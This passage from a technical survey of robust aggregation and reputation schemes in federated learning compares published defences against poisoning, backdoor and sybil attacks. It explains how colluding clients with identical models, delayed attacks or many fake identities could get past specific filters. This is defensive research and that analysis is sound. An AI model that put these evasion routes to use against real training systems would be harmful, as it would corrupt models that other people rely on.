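Later experiments do include the geometric median. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them attackers, for 25 rounds and with five random seeds. A Dirichlet distribution with parameter α = 0.3 divided the classes unevenly among the clients (a lower α makes the split more uneven). The table gives final accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations. Multi-Krum averages several of Krum's best-scoring models, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging.

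| Rule | Stealthy shift | Reversed update | Large Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 68.1 ± 4.9 | 55.1 ± 10.7 | 9.4 ± 1.6 |
| Median | 49.2 ± 3.4 | 46.9 ± 6.4 | 71.3 ± 2.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 ± 4.5 | 47.2 ± 1.5 | 9.6 ± 0.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 ± 9.4 | 55.2 ± 5.5 | 72.6 ± 2.1 |
| Geometric median | 60.9 ± 6.2 | 60.2 ± 6.4 | 72.6 ± 2.4 |
| FedTether | 68.5 ± 5.2 | 60.0 ± 3.7 | 72.4 ± 1.9 |

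In the middle column, a single run could easily have put federated averaging ahead of the geometric median. This is a reason to be careful with Simeon's results, which were not repeated.

In the first column, every established robust rule does worse than no defence. Al-Masri attributes this to the rules penalising honest clients with unusual data. The geometric median's loss of about eight points must also depend on the attack, because that rule did as well as FedTether under Gaussian noise with similarly uneven data. A plausible reason is that the stealthy models lie near the centre and take weight from honest models further out.

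Simeon wasn't among the rules tested, but its weights fall faster with distance than the geometric median's. A client three times as far away as another gets a third of the other's weight under the geometric median and a ninth in Simeon's final average. Judging from the formulas, Simeon would probably match the geometric median against the noise and do no better against the stealthy shift, though uneven data could affect it in ways the simplified calculation leaves out.

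FedTether avoids the problem by ignoring ordinary differences in distance. The server computes the coordinate-wise median of the updates and each client's squared distance $e_i$ from it, and converts the distance into a score:

$$z_i = \frac{e_i - \mathrm{median}(e)}{\text{scale}}, \qquad \gamma_i = e^{-2\max(0,\; z_i - 3)}.$$

The scale is a robust measure of how much the distances vary, and it can't fall below half the median distance $e$. Clients with a score of 3 or less have $\gamma_i = 1$. The server then multiplies $\gamma_i$ by the client's number of training examples. When no client scores above 3, the result is exactly federated averaging.

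Like Simeon, FedTether makes a client's weight fall exponentially with squared distance, but it gives no bonus for being unusually close. If 40% of the clients sent identical copies at distance s, they would keep about 40% of the weight in FedTether, whereas they would end up with all of it in Simeon. They could still do as much damage as plain averaging allows, and more if they overstated how much training data they had. At the minimum scale, a client can also be √2.5 ≈ 1.6 times as far from the median as a typical client without losing any weight.

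Al-Masri tested only attackers who don't coordinate or adapt. The stealthy shift is modelled on *A Little Is Enough*, but each attacker acts alone. In a larger test of that attack, with 20 of 50 clients taking part in each round, FedTether reached 60.1% and plain averaging 61.2%, compared with 44.4% for the median and 22.5% for Multi-Krum. Plain averaging scored highest, so the attack was too mild to show how well a rule resists coordinated shifts.

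### Attacks with the same name

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because attacks with the same name can vary greatly in strength. In Al-Masri's version of the update-reversal attack, for example, attackers send their honest update with the sign changed. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) also multiplies it by four. If the honest update has size U, the attackers' update lies 2U from the honest average in the first version and 5U in the second. With 30% attackers, plain averaging kept 55% accuracy against the first version, more than the median did. Against the second, plain averaging fell to 10% with only 20% attackers, while the median reached 85%.

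The same problem appears with Gaussian noise. Al-Masri's median kept 71% accuracy with three attackers among ten clients. In *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), which used the same numbers of clients and attackers, the median's accuracy fell to 14% or below on CIFAR-10. The noise in *FedGreed* has a mean of 0.1 in every parameter instead of zero, so all the attackers push the model in the same direction every round. This probably explains part of the gap, although the networks and training methods also differed.

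Krum's record against backdoors is just as mixed. It did worst in Simeon's test and let through 95% of the triggered images in *A Little Is Enough*. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports the opposite order in a study of aircraft-engine maintenance with four clients and five seeds. The backdoor succeeded in 94.9% of cases under federated averaging, 49.8% under the median or trimmed mean (which are identical with four clients), and 6.4% under Krum. Krum's theoretical guarantee can't explain this result, because it doesn't cover even one attacker among four clients.

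In the same study, Krum had the same prediction error, 23.81 ± 10.01, under three different untargeted attacks, so the attacks evidently didn't affect which models it selected. Its error still varied widely between runs, probably because it relied on one honest client and discarded the rest.

The attackers' distance from the other clients could explain why these backdoor results differ. Attackers who shrink or clamp their models can look central, while those who train on poisoned data and send the result unchanged may stand out. A backdoor test is therefore weak evidence about a rule unless the attackers have tried to get close. In a common test on three datasets, *BackFed* found that popular defences and attacks both did less well than earlier papers had claimed.

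### Estimating who is honest

Several newer rules share Simeon's main selling point, that the server doesn't have to know the number of attackers. The one closest to Simeon is the Bayesian method of Karakulev and colleagues. It gives each client a probability $q_k$ of being honest and repeats three steps:

1. Average the models $w_k$, weighting each by $q_k$, to get the estimate $\bar w$.
2. Compute one common variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared distance from $\bar w$ with the same weights.
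3. Estimate the share of attackers as $\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k q_k$, and update the probabilities with

$$q_k = \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{p_k}\right)^{-1}, \qquad p_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\,e^{-\lVert w_k - \bar w\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

This is iterative filtering with a different weight function. The common variance makes it harder for one planted model to dominate the estimate. In Simeon, a single client very close to the estimate lowers the harmonic mean h and with it every other client's weight. With the common variance, one such client among ten lowers $\sigma^2$ by only about a tenth. But each model is still an attractor, because if one client ever holds nearly all the weight, $\sigma^2$ and the other clients' probabilities approach zero.

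The method also depends on the scale of the models, because its formula in effect compares $p_k$ with a fixed density of 1 for attackers. Doubling every distance therefore changes the probabilities, whereas it would leave Simeon's weights the same.

As with Simeon, the printed algorithm can't have produced the results. It starts with every $q_k$ equal to 1, which makes ε zero. The update then returns 1 for every client, so every iteration computes the plain average. Karakulev and colleagues' published code presumably starts from a lower value.

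They tested the method with 20 clients. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for moderately uneven data (α = 0.5). The first two columns show accuracy under reversed updates, and the last two show how often a backdoor triggered by a small pixel pattern succeeded.

| Rule | Accuracy, 20% attackers | Accuracy, 40% | Backdoor success, 20% | Backdoor success, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
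| Federated averaging | 10 | 10 | 99 | 100 |
| Median | 85 | 64 | 47 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 84 | 64 | 98 | 100 |
| Geometric median | 86 | 78 | 15 | 96 |
| Multi-Krum | 90 | 88 | 8 | 8 |
| Bayesian method | 89 | 88 | 8 | 8 |

Multi-Krum matches the Bayesian method, but the server told it exactly how many models to keep. The Bayesian method worked that out for itself.

These are the most encouraging results for Simeon, even though it wasn't tested. Its weights are exponential in squared distance too, and it also starts from one common variance. The geometric median's failure against 40% attackers fits the earlier calculation, in which a distant group of that size moves the geometric median by 0.89 honest spreads and Simeon by 0.07. Simeon would probably have kept this backdoor out. But the attackers trained on altered pictures and sent the resulting models without trying to keep them close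 to the honest ones.

A third configuration had up to 45% attackers, who misbehaved only in some rounds. Most rules handled it better than a constant 40%, although Karakulev and colleagues call it highly challenging. The median's accuracy under reversed updates was 88%, compared with 64% under the constant 40%, and the backdoor success rate under the geometric median was 30%, compared with 96%. Taking rounds off to avoid detection doesn't help attackers against a rule that keeps no record of earlier rounds.

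Karakulev and colleagues also prove an error bound, but for a simpler rule than the one they ran. The simpler rule requires the server to know the number of attackers. It excludes that many clients, chosen so that the remaining models lie as close together as possible, and averages the rest. With three attackers among ten clients, its squared error is at most 7 times the honest models' mean squared distance from their average, and no rule can guarantee a factor below 0.75. The loop they ran only approximates this search and may stop at a local optimum, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

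Even the exact search doesn't exclude a group of attackers whose models are close together. If eight of 20 clients are attackers who submit the same model, at distance s from the honest average, the closest subset of 12 contains all eight attackers and only four honest clients. This moves the result by about 0.67s, compared with 1.0s for Simeon and 0.4s for plain averaging.

### Estimating how many are dishonest

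ArKrum, from *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (Yang and Imam, 2025), estimates f more directly, from gaps in the distances. For each client, the server sorts the squared distances to all the others, drops the extreme ones, and finds the split that best divides the rest into a near group and a far group. The size of the far group is that client's estimate of f. The server computes Krum scores with these estimates, picks the best client, and averages the models closest to that client's.

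With 48 attackers among 100 clients, ArKrum did about as well as a Multi-Krum that knew the number of attackers, both against noise with a standard deviation of 1 and against noise ten times larger. It did so both in recognizing handwritten digits and in classifying the sentiment of tweets. When the attackers relabelled their data, every version of Krum failed on both tasks, whether the clients' data was similar or uneven, though the plain average still worked on the digits with uneven data. Even the versions of Krum that knew the number of attackers failed, because the models trained on relabelled data were too similar to the honest ones for distance to tell them apart.

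Estimating f separately for each client may also open a loophole. If 48 colluders send the same model, each model is at distance zero from 47 others and far from those of the 52 honest clients, so the estimate of f for each colluder is 52. Their Krum scores are then sums of zeros, the lowest possible, and the server averages only the colluders' models. A limit on the estimate would prevent this, but Yang and Imam don't mention one in their description, and they leave coordinated attacks to future work.

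Spectral filters can catch such groups, but those that Zhu and colleagues analysed depend on both the share of attackers and the variance among honest clients. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) removes the need for a variance threshold with a filter called CAF, which instead stops when the total weight falls below n − 2f. With 20 clients and f = 8, CAF stops only when less than a fifth of the starting weight remains, so honest clients also lose a lot of weight. The server still has to supply f.

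### Using trusted data

FedGreed, the method of Kritharakis and colleagues, also does not need f, and it can work with a dishonest majority because the server has its own data. The server measures each submitted model's loss on this reference data and ranks the models from best to worst. It starts with the best model, adds the next to the average, and continues until the loss stops falling.

The tests used ten clients, of whom three, five or eight turned malicious in the tenth of 50 rounds and relabelled their training images. The data were mildly uneven (α = 1). The figures below are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs and over the rounds after the attack began.

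| Rule | 3 attackers | 5 attackers | 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 53.8 | 30.9 | 9.4 |
| Median | 55.4 | 33.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 49.7 | 22.7 | 6.3 |
| FedGreed | 63.2 | 61.6 | 52.5 |

Without an attack FedGreed reached about 65%, so it lost little accuracy even when half the clients were malicious. This doesn't contradict the example of the two halves, because the reference data gives the server information it lacked in that example. But the reference set was large. The server used half of the 10,000 test images, as many labelled images as the average client had for training.

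The method failed when the clients' data were very uneven (α = 0.1). With just three attackers sending Gaussian noise, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, while Multi-Krum reached 24%. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a model trained on only a few classes does so badly on balanced reference data that its loss is similar to that of random noise. They didn't test a backdoor, which can't be detected from the loss on clean images.

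Such experiments cannot replace a test of Simeon with a dishonest majority, because Simeon has no reference data. The closest test its designers ran was the sybil test, in which attackers made up 40% of the clients.

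## Reputation carried from round to round

Most of the rules described so far compare each model only with the others from the same round. Simeon may do the same, depending on how one reads its starting weights. A server can also keep a score for each client and use it in later rounds. The filter then checks whether a model looks suspicious in the current round, and the server adds up the results over time to get the client's reputation.

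Adding up a filter's decisions over many rounds helps when each decision is weak evidence. Suppose that a filter rejects an honest client's model in 25% of rounds and an attacker's in 40%. A single rejection hardly distinguishes them. Over 100 rounds, an honest client collects about 25 rejections and an attacker about 40, with a standard deviation of four or five. If the server distrusts every client with more than 32 rejections, it misjudges about 4% of the honest clients and 6% of the attackers.

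This calculation assumes that honest clients are rejected only by chance. But the Welsh speaker's phone sends an unusual model every time for the same reason, so a longer record only reinforces the mistake. The calculation also assumes that the filter rejects attackers more often than honest clients. Colluders who send identical models close to the honest average could score higher than honest clients, and a record would add to their advantage.

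Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, motivate reputation partly with a result by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021). They say it shows that an aggregation rule that ignores earlier rounds can't reach a good solution, however long training lasts. But they note that the 2021 work uses history to improve the optimisation, not to judge whether clients are trustworthy. The 2021 result therefore doesn't show that reputation scores help.

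### Counting good and bad rounds

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) presents Adaptive Federated Averaging, which keeps a simple count. In each round, the server averages the models and measures how similar each model's direction is to the average. It removes the models with unusual similarity scores, averages the rest, and repeats until it finds no more outliers. This iterative filtering removes models instead of reweighting them.

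A client gets a good mark if its model survives and a bad mark if the server removes it. After $g_k$ good marks and $b_k$ bad ones, the estimated probability that client k provides good models is

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_0 + g_k}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + g_k + b_k},$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are imaginary good and bad marks that every client starts with. The server multiplies each client's usual weight by $p_k$. It also blocks a client once it is confident enough that the client's true probability is below one half.

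A count like this gives old behaviour a lot of weight. If each client starts with one good and one bad mark, a client that has behaved well for 30 rounds has a score of 31/32, or 0.97, and needs 30 bad rounds to fall to 0.5. An attacker can exploit this by training honestly at first and attacking later.

The blocking rule can be too harsh on new clients. If the server blocks at 95% confidence, a new client is blocked after four bad rounds in a row, while a client with 30 good rounds is blocked only after 45 bad rounds in a row. An honest newcomer with unusual data could easily be blocked, and a blocked client can't send the good models that would clear its record.

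### How fast to forget

The usual remedy is to let old marks fade. The server can update a reputation R with

$$R \leftarrow 0.9R + 0.1m,$$

where m is 1 for a good round and 0 for a bad one. A full score then falls below 0.5 after seven bad rounds, because $0.9^7 = 0.48$. A score of zero rises above 0.5 after seven good rounds, so an early mistake does less lasting harm.

The drawback is weaker evidence. For each score, the table gives the number of equally weighted rounds whose average would be just as precise. The last two rows are for methods described below.

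| Score | Rounds of evidence | Bad rounds until a high score reaches 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Count of all rounds | all | 30, after 30 good ones |
| Average that keeps 95% of the old score | 39 | 14 |
| Average that keeps 90% | 19 | 7 |
| Chu and colleagues, default settings | 4 | 2 |
| R2-NNM with reputation at half strength | 3 | 1 |

With 19 rounds of evidence, the server in the earlier example would misjudge about a quarter of the clients, compared with about 5% after a full count of 100 rounds. A server that forgets old rounds fast enough to respond to a delayed attack therefore loses much of the benefit of keeping a record.

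When reputation is averaged over rounds, an attacker's score also can't fall far below its share of good rounds. A client that attacks in 30% of rounds still has an average reputation of 0.7, even if the filter catches every attack.

Some attacks need only one round. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) cites an earlier demonstration in which a single client planted a backdoor with one manipulated update. Lowering that client's reputation afterwards doesn't undo the damage, so the filter has to stop the update when it arrives.

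### Marking every parameter

Chu and colleagues built their method for a browser extension that recognises web pages on sensitive topics such as health and religion. The server first narrows the range of values for any parameter on which clients differ by more than 2. It then gives each value a confidence score, using the line-fitting method of Fu and colleagues, and replaces any value that scores 0.1 or less with the median. Replaced values count against a client's reputation, and accepted values count towards it.

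The score comes from *subjective logic*, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With P good marks and N bad ones, the client's reputation for the round is

$$R = \frac{\kappa P + Wa}{\kappa P + \eta N + W}.$$

By default, κ = 0.3 and η = 0.7, so a bad mark counts more than twice as much as a good one. The constants W = 2 and a = 0.5 give a client with no marks a score of 0.5, but they hardly affect scores for a large model, where a single round produces a mark for every parameter. A client with 10% of its values replaced scores about 0.79, and one with 30% replaced scores 0.5.

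The server averages these scores over the current round and the previous ten, multiplying the weight by $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ for each round further back. The latest round counts for about 40% of the average, so two completely bad rounds bring a full score down to 0.37. An attacker can't use a good record to get past the filter, because the server checks and repairs every value before it uses reputations.

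The last step is harsher because the server rescales the reputations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 would become weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. The lowest-scoring client loses all its influence even if every client is honest, and a client with permanently unusual data could lose it in every round.

Honest clients can end up with different scores. When 50 volunteers labelled pages about COVID-19, their final reputations ranged from very low to very high, with most in between. Chu and colleagues attribute this to different ideas of what counts as sensitive. The trained model reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for an older classifier, but the older one had no training data about COVID-19, so the gain can't be credited to reputation.

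#### The convergence result

Chu and colleagues prove that training converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, the gradients have bounded size and variance, and every client takes part in every round. The attackers' share plus some error terms must also stay below one half. With high probability, the model $w_t$ after t rounds then satisfies

$$\lVert w_t - w^* \rVert \le (1 - Lr)^t\,\lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{L}.$$

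Here $w^*$ is the best model, r is the learning rate, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and N is now the number of parameters. The first term shrinks with every round, but the second remains.

In the theorem, $\Delta_2$ is an error bound for the coordinate-wise median, based on the work of Yin and colleagues, and $\Delta_1$ limits how far the new method can deviate from that median. The resulting bound is looser than the median's own and doesn't depend on the forgetting rate or the window length, so the theorem doesn't show that carrying reputation between rounds helps. The theorem also assumes weights proportional to the reputations, without the rescaling to 0 and 1.

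The printed bound is also too loose to be useful. With ten clients, the default settings and thousands of parameters, $\Delta_1$ is at least about 180. That allows a typical error of 180/L in every parameter, although the server has already forced the clients' values to within 2 of each other. The formula doesn't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that the error falls as the number of parameters grows.

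The convergence rate is also wrong, because the proof replaces a subtracted quantity with an upper bound, which reverses the inequality. Correcting this would replace L with the loss's smallest curvature, making convergence slower and the remaining error larger.

#### The experiments

The main experiment used 442,190 web pages, ten clients and 100 rounds. Three clients were malicious and either relabelled health pages as non-sensitive or trained a backdoor triggered by common health words. The method's accuracy was at least 1.4% higher than that of six alternatives under relabelling, and 3.5% to 33.6% higher under the backdoor attack. Chu and colleagues didn't test the method without the reputation carried between rounds, so the filter alone may account for the whole improvement.

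They also tested attackers who poisoned their data only once every 30 rounds. This did less damage than constant poisoning, and every method kept the attack's success rate low, including those that keep no record of clients from earlier rounds.

In a shorter test with eight attackers among ten clients, the attackers' weights were zero from the second round on, but Chu and colleagues don't give the accuracy. The result can't hold for every attack, because if eight of the ten clients agree on a value, that value is the median.

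They argue that attackers can't adapt to the reputation system because only the server can compute the scores. But attackers don't need exact scores if they can use their own models to estimate how much honest models vary, as in *A Little Is Enough*.

### A record that can't override the filter

Hybrid Reputation Aggregation, the method of Sheikhi and colleagues, multiplies a client's record by its current mark. The server computes the geometric median of the models and each model's distance Δ from it. The mark φ is 1 up to a distance of 3, falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance of 7, and stays there. The reputation and the client's weight in the average are

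$$r \leftarrow \rho r + (1-\rho)\varphi, \qquad \text{weight} = r\varphi.$$

Even after a thousand rounds of perfect behavior, a client gets no weight if its next model is more than 7 away. A client that misbehaved in the past recovers gradually because the server never blocks any client permanently.

Multiplying the mark by the reputation also lowers a client's weight more for repeated deviation than for a single lapse. If a normally reliable client is once at a distance of 5, its mark is 0.5 and its weight is about 0.5. If it is at that distance in every round, its reputation also settles at 0.5, so its weight falls to 0.25. This reduction is appropriate for a persistent attacker but not for the Welsh speaker's phone. An attacker that always stays within a distance of 3 keeps a perfect reputation.

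Sheikhi and colleagues used ten clients, seven of them malicious, to train a simple classifier to recognise attacks in 5G network traffic. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Current mark and reputation | 98.66 |
| Current mark only | 84.77 |
| Reputation only | 78.52 |

This is the most direct evidence here that carrying reputation between rounds improves a filter. The paper attributes the weakness of reputation alone to the first rounds, when attackers haven't yet lost their standing. However, the seven attackers can't all have sent the same model, because the geometric median would then have been that model. Success against this majority therefore depends on the attackers' models being scattered.

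The statistics also need checking. The full method's accuracy has a reported standard deviation of zero over five runs. According to the text, every comparison is statistically significant, but six of the nine printed p-values are above 0.05. The p-value for Krum is 0.66, although Krum scored 23.7 ± 18.1, about 75 points below the full method. A gap that large should give a p-value far below 0.05.

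The method doesn't require the number of attackers as an input, but unlike Simeon it does require suitable distance limits. Raising the upper limit from 7 to 20, with the lower one still at 3, cut accuracy to 72.6%. Under the formula Sheikhi and colleagues give, a higher limit excludes fewer clients, so the drop more likely came from letting in more attackers than from excluding too many honest clients, which is their explanation.

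The paper acknowledges that an attacker could build trust and then attack selectively, and suggests adding a forgetting factor. The parameter ρ is already one, but the paper doesn't give its value, so the speed of forgetting in the tests is unknown.

### Penalties larger than rewards

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) makes trust harder to gain than to lose. Each client's score starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one, staying between 0 and 1. A client with a score of 1 drops to 0.40 after four suspicious rounds and needs 12 good rounds to return to 1.

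A client therefore needs three good rounds to make up for each bad one. If it attacks in 30% of rounds and the server detects every attack, its score falls by 0.10 per ten rounds on average, whereas an ordinary average would leave the score near 0.7. The score rises if the client attacks in fewer than a quarter of rounds, or if it attacks in 30% but the server misses more than a sixth of the attacks. An honest client's score also drifts towards zero if the filter wrongly flags it in more than a quarter of rounds.

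The server judges each client by three measures:

- **Consistency:** how closely the direction of its update matches a running average of its earlier updates.
- **Anomaly:** how far its update is from the average of all updates, after scaling each parameter by its normal variation.
- **Timing:** how regularly it takes part and how much its response time varies.

The consistency measure can catch a client that changes its behaviour, but a client that attacks in the same direction from the start looks consistent. The server combines each client's measures and compares the result with a threshold, which rises as training settles and falls when many clients look suspicious. A client below the threshold gets reduced weight, and one below half the threshold gets none. Younesi and colleagues intend this gradual exclusion to let honest clients recover.

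It isn't clear how much the carried score affects the average. In the pseudocode, the server raises or lowers each score at the end of a round, but then recomputes it from the three measures before combining the next round's models. If the pseudocode is taken literally, these adjustments of 0.05 and 0.15 affect which clients the server selects, but not how much weight their models get.

Younesi and colleagues ran their experiments with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each of 200 rounds. Under a noise attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.2% with 5% attackers and 85.1% with 30%. With 30% attackers, it fell to 80.0% when they removed the reputation decay, and to 76.7% when they removed the gradual exclusion. With 20% attackers who behaved well 70% of the time, the full method reached 87.0%, compared with 88.6% under noise.

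It failed against the coordinated shift from *A Little Is Enough*. The filter couldn't detect the attack, and the reputation record didn't make up for that. On CIFAR-10, the reported F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.29, and the loss rose from 1.49 without an attack to 3.85. Younesi and colleagues describe the F1 scores as measuring how well the server detects attackers, but they also report 0.86 for a run with no attackers to detect, so these may be the trained model's classification scores.

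### Reputation inside the filter

In R2-NNM, the method of *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, reputation also affects what the filter sees. The server replaces each model with a weighted average of itself and its k nearest neighbours. For client i, the weight of each model j in this group is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1-\gamma}{k+1} + \gamma\,\frac{L_j}{\sum_l L_l},$$

where $L_j$ is client j's reputation and γ rises from zero during a warm-up period. Multi-Krum then selects the most central of these mixed models. A client's mark C combines whether the server selected it with how its distance from the others compares with the median distance. The server updates the reputation with

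$$L \leftarrow \beta L + (1-\beta)C, \qquad \beta = 0.95(1-\gamma).$$

Clients that the filter repeatedly rejects lose influence over their neighbours' mixed models. But if an attacker builds up trust before it attacks, its parameters have extra weight in its honest neighbours' mixed models. Under Hybrid Reputation Aggregation, a good record can't raise a client's weight above its current score.

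The formula for β also makes the server keep less of a client's old score as γ, the weight on reputation, increases. At γ = 0, the server keeps 95% of the old score. At γ = 0.5, it keeps 47.5%, so one completely bad round takes a full score below one half. At γ = 1, it keeps none, and the reputation is only the latest mark. In one test on traffic signs, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the share of malicious clients detected from 97% to 92%.

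The main experiments used 20 clients, six of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, under a backdoor attack that optimises its trigger during training, R2-NNM detected 98.4% of the attackers and rejected 24.3% of the honest clients. The same filter without reputation had identical rates. Under FLARE's rewards and penalties, honest clients rejected that often would gain almost no trust.

A further test on small pictures of clothing delayed the backdoor attack until round 30 or 60 of 100. All figures are percentages.

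| Rule | Backdoor success, start at 0 / 30 / 60 | Honest clients rejected, start at 0 / 30 / 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.8 / 9.7 / 9.7 | 7 / 18 / 26 |
| Neighbour mixing without reputation | 9.8 / 9.7 / 9.6 | 0 / 7 / 13 |
| R2-NNM | 9.7 / 9.6 / 9.6 | 0 / 7 / 13 |

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* says that accumulated reputation gives the lowest attack success rate at every starting time, but the differences are at most 0.2 percentage points, and the version without reputation does equally well at round 60. With ten classes, a success rate near 10% is about what one would expect without a working backdoor, so the attack failed against all three rules. Testing whether reputation helps would require an attack that gets past the filter at least some of the time.

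The paper attributes the growing number of wrongly rejected clients to late attackers having had more time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that Multi-Krum keeps 13 of the 20 models whether or not anyone is attacking. Before the attack, all 20 clients behave honestly and it must still reject seven of them, or 35%. Once it rejects all six attackers, it has to reject only one of the 14 honest clients, or 7%. Averaged over 100 rounds, these rates give 7%, 16% and 24% for the three starting times, close to the reported figures.

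In a simulation for the clothing pictures with uneven data, honest clients ended with an average reputation of 0.82 and malicious ones with 0.10. The simulation used the measured error rates to decide at random, in each round, whether the filter accepted a client. Every honest client had the same chance of rejection each time, so the simulation left out the possibility that the filter keeps rejecting an honest client because of its data.

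## What false identities do to the guarantees

A reputation belongs to an identity, and one attacker may hold many identities. How many depends on how hard they are to obtain. If each requires a hospital licence, the attacker will probably never get enough to make up half the clients. If each requires only an email address, a short script can register enough to exceed the fraction of malicious clients that the filter tolerates.

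### Telling clients apart without an authority

The basic results come from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do work for one another. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur examined whether members of such a network can tell how many participants they are dealing with. In his model, participants know one another only through messages. An honest participant presents one identity, and a faulty one may present several. A participant can check whether two identities belong to different participants in three ways: ask a trusted agency, test the identities directly, or accept the word of other identities that have already passed a check.

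A test has to demand something that one participant couldn't do alone. For example, each identity might have to solve its own computational puzzle within a time limit, or store a large file that can't be compressed. Douceur proves four limits on testing and vouching:

1. A participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest one that the test must admit can pass as ρ participants (rounded down).
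2. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, one participant can present any number of identities, because it can reuse the same resources for each test.
3. If q accepted identities are enough to vouch for a new one, q faulty participants can vouch for any number of false ones.
4. If the honest participants don't coordinate the times of their tests, even the weakest faulty participant can pass as C/q participants, where C is the number of honest ones. It shows a different identity to each group of q, and each group vouches for the one it tested.

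Douceur concludes that if a faulty participant can present g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of false identities tolerates only a share φ/g of faulty participants. This limit is a little too strict, because the extra identities also increase the total number of identities. With φ = 1/2 and g = 10, the formula gives a limit of one faulty participant in 20, but honest identities remain the majority until one participant in 11 is faulty.

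Although a federated server is central, it is not an identity authority if it knows its clients only by their messages. It is then in the position of Douceur's tester, and the first two limits apply directly. The second is a serious problem in the open systems that Malecki and colleagues assume, where clients join between rounds, because the server would have to retest every client whenever a new one joined. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the server can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored file, so an attacker can't reuse the space for another identity. But the file would also fill most of the storage on every honest client's phone.

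Taking part in training doesn't prove that clients are distinct either, because an attacker can train one model, add a little noise to 30 copies, and submit them under 30 names.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reads Douceur's result as proof that only trusted certification could eliminate sybils completely. It also notes that he gives no method for ensuring each participant gets only one certificate.

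### Why a rule can't treat all identities alike

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) studies networks in which participants rate one another and a function turns the ratings into reputations. It shows that no symmetric function, meaning one that depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who anyone is, is sybilproof. A scoring formula of this kind therefore cannot guarantee that sybils gain nothing once they get in.

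This is plausible because an attacker can use sybils to copy the whole network, including all the ratings. The copy of the best-rated participant then has the same position as the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score.

Asymmetric reputation functions measure reputation from one participant's viewpoint by following paths of trust outwards from it. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such functions are sybilproof. Whether a function counts as sybilproof depends on how a successful attack is defined. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) shows that an earlier impossibility result by Seuken and Parkes no longer holds under stricter definitions of what an attacker gains.

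The copying argument also applies to Simeon, although the theorem doesn't apply directly because Simeon's clients send models instead of ratings. Suppose there are 20 honest clients and 20 sybils, and each sybil copies a different honest model and adds the same shift to it. The server receives two clusters of the same size and shape. Any rule that ignores who sent which model must treat them alike, as in the earlier example of the two halves. The attacker can imitate the honest cluster well even without the honest models, by training 20 models on parts of its own data and shifting those.

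To break the tie, the server needs some information about one of the clusters. Records from earlier rounds can provide this if the honest clients joined first, since their records then serve as the trusted starting point. How long this advantage lasts depends on how the server treats newcomers.

### What a newcomer's reputation should be

A client with a bad record can abandon its identity and register under a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed how such fresh starts affect cooperation in online communities. In their model, random pairs of players meet each period. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. Newcomers replace a fraction α of the players each period. Everyone can see the history of every name, and players occasionally make mistakes.

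With permanent names, almost full cooperation is stable, because players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous period. With free names, a cheat simply returns as a newcomer. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means that they cooperate while established players often cheat them. A new name then costs more than a player can gain by cheating. The average payoff per period is

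$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

For α = 0.1, this is 0.947 instead of 1, so each player loses about half a point over an average stay of ten periods. Friedman and Resnick prove that, for α below 0.3, no other equilibrium does noticeably better when there are many players and mistakes are rare. In this model, distrust of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable when players can change names freely.

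The theorem is about players who want a high payoff and use one name at a time, so it does not cover a saboteur with 40 simultaneous names. But the comparison between a damaged name and a new one still applies. If a server starts newcomers at 0.5, as *OpenCLAW-Nexus* does, any attacker whose reputation has fallen below 0.5 gains by registering again, so the server cannot effectively impose a reputation lower than the starting one.

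Many simultaneous newcomers can also outweigh the established clients. Suppose that 20 established clients each have a reputation of 1 and the server weights models by reputation. Ten sybils that start at 0.5 have 5 of the 25 total, or 20% of the weight, and forty have 20 of 40, or half. With a lower starting reputation, sybils need greater numbers to reach half the weight (200 at 0.1 and 2,000 at 0.01), but enough of them can still gain any share short of 100%.

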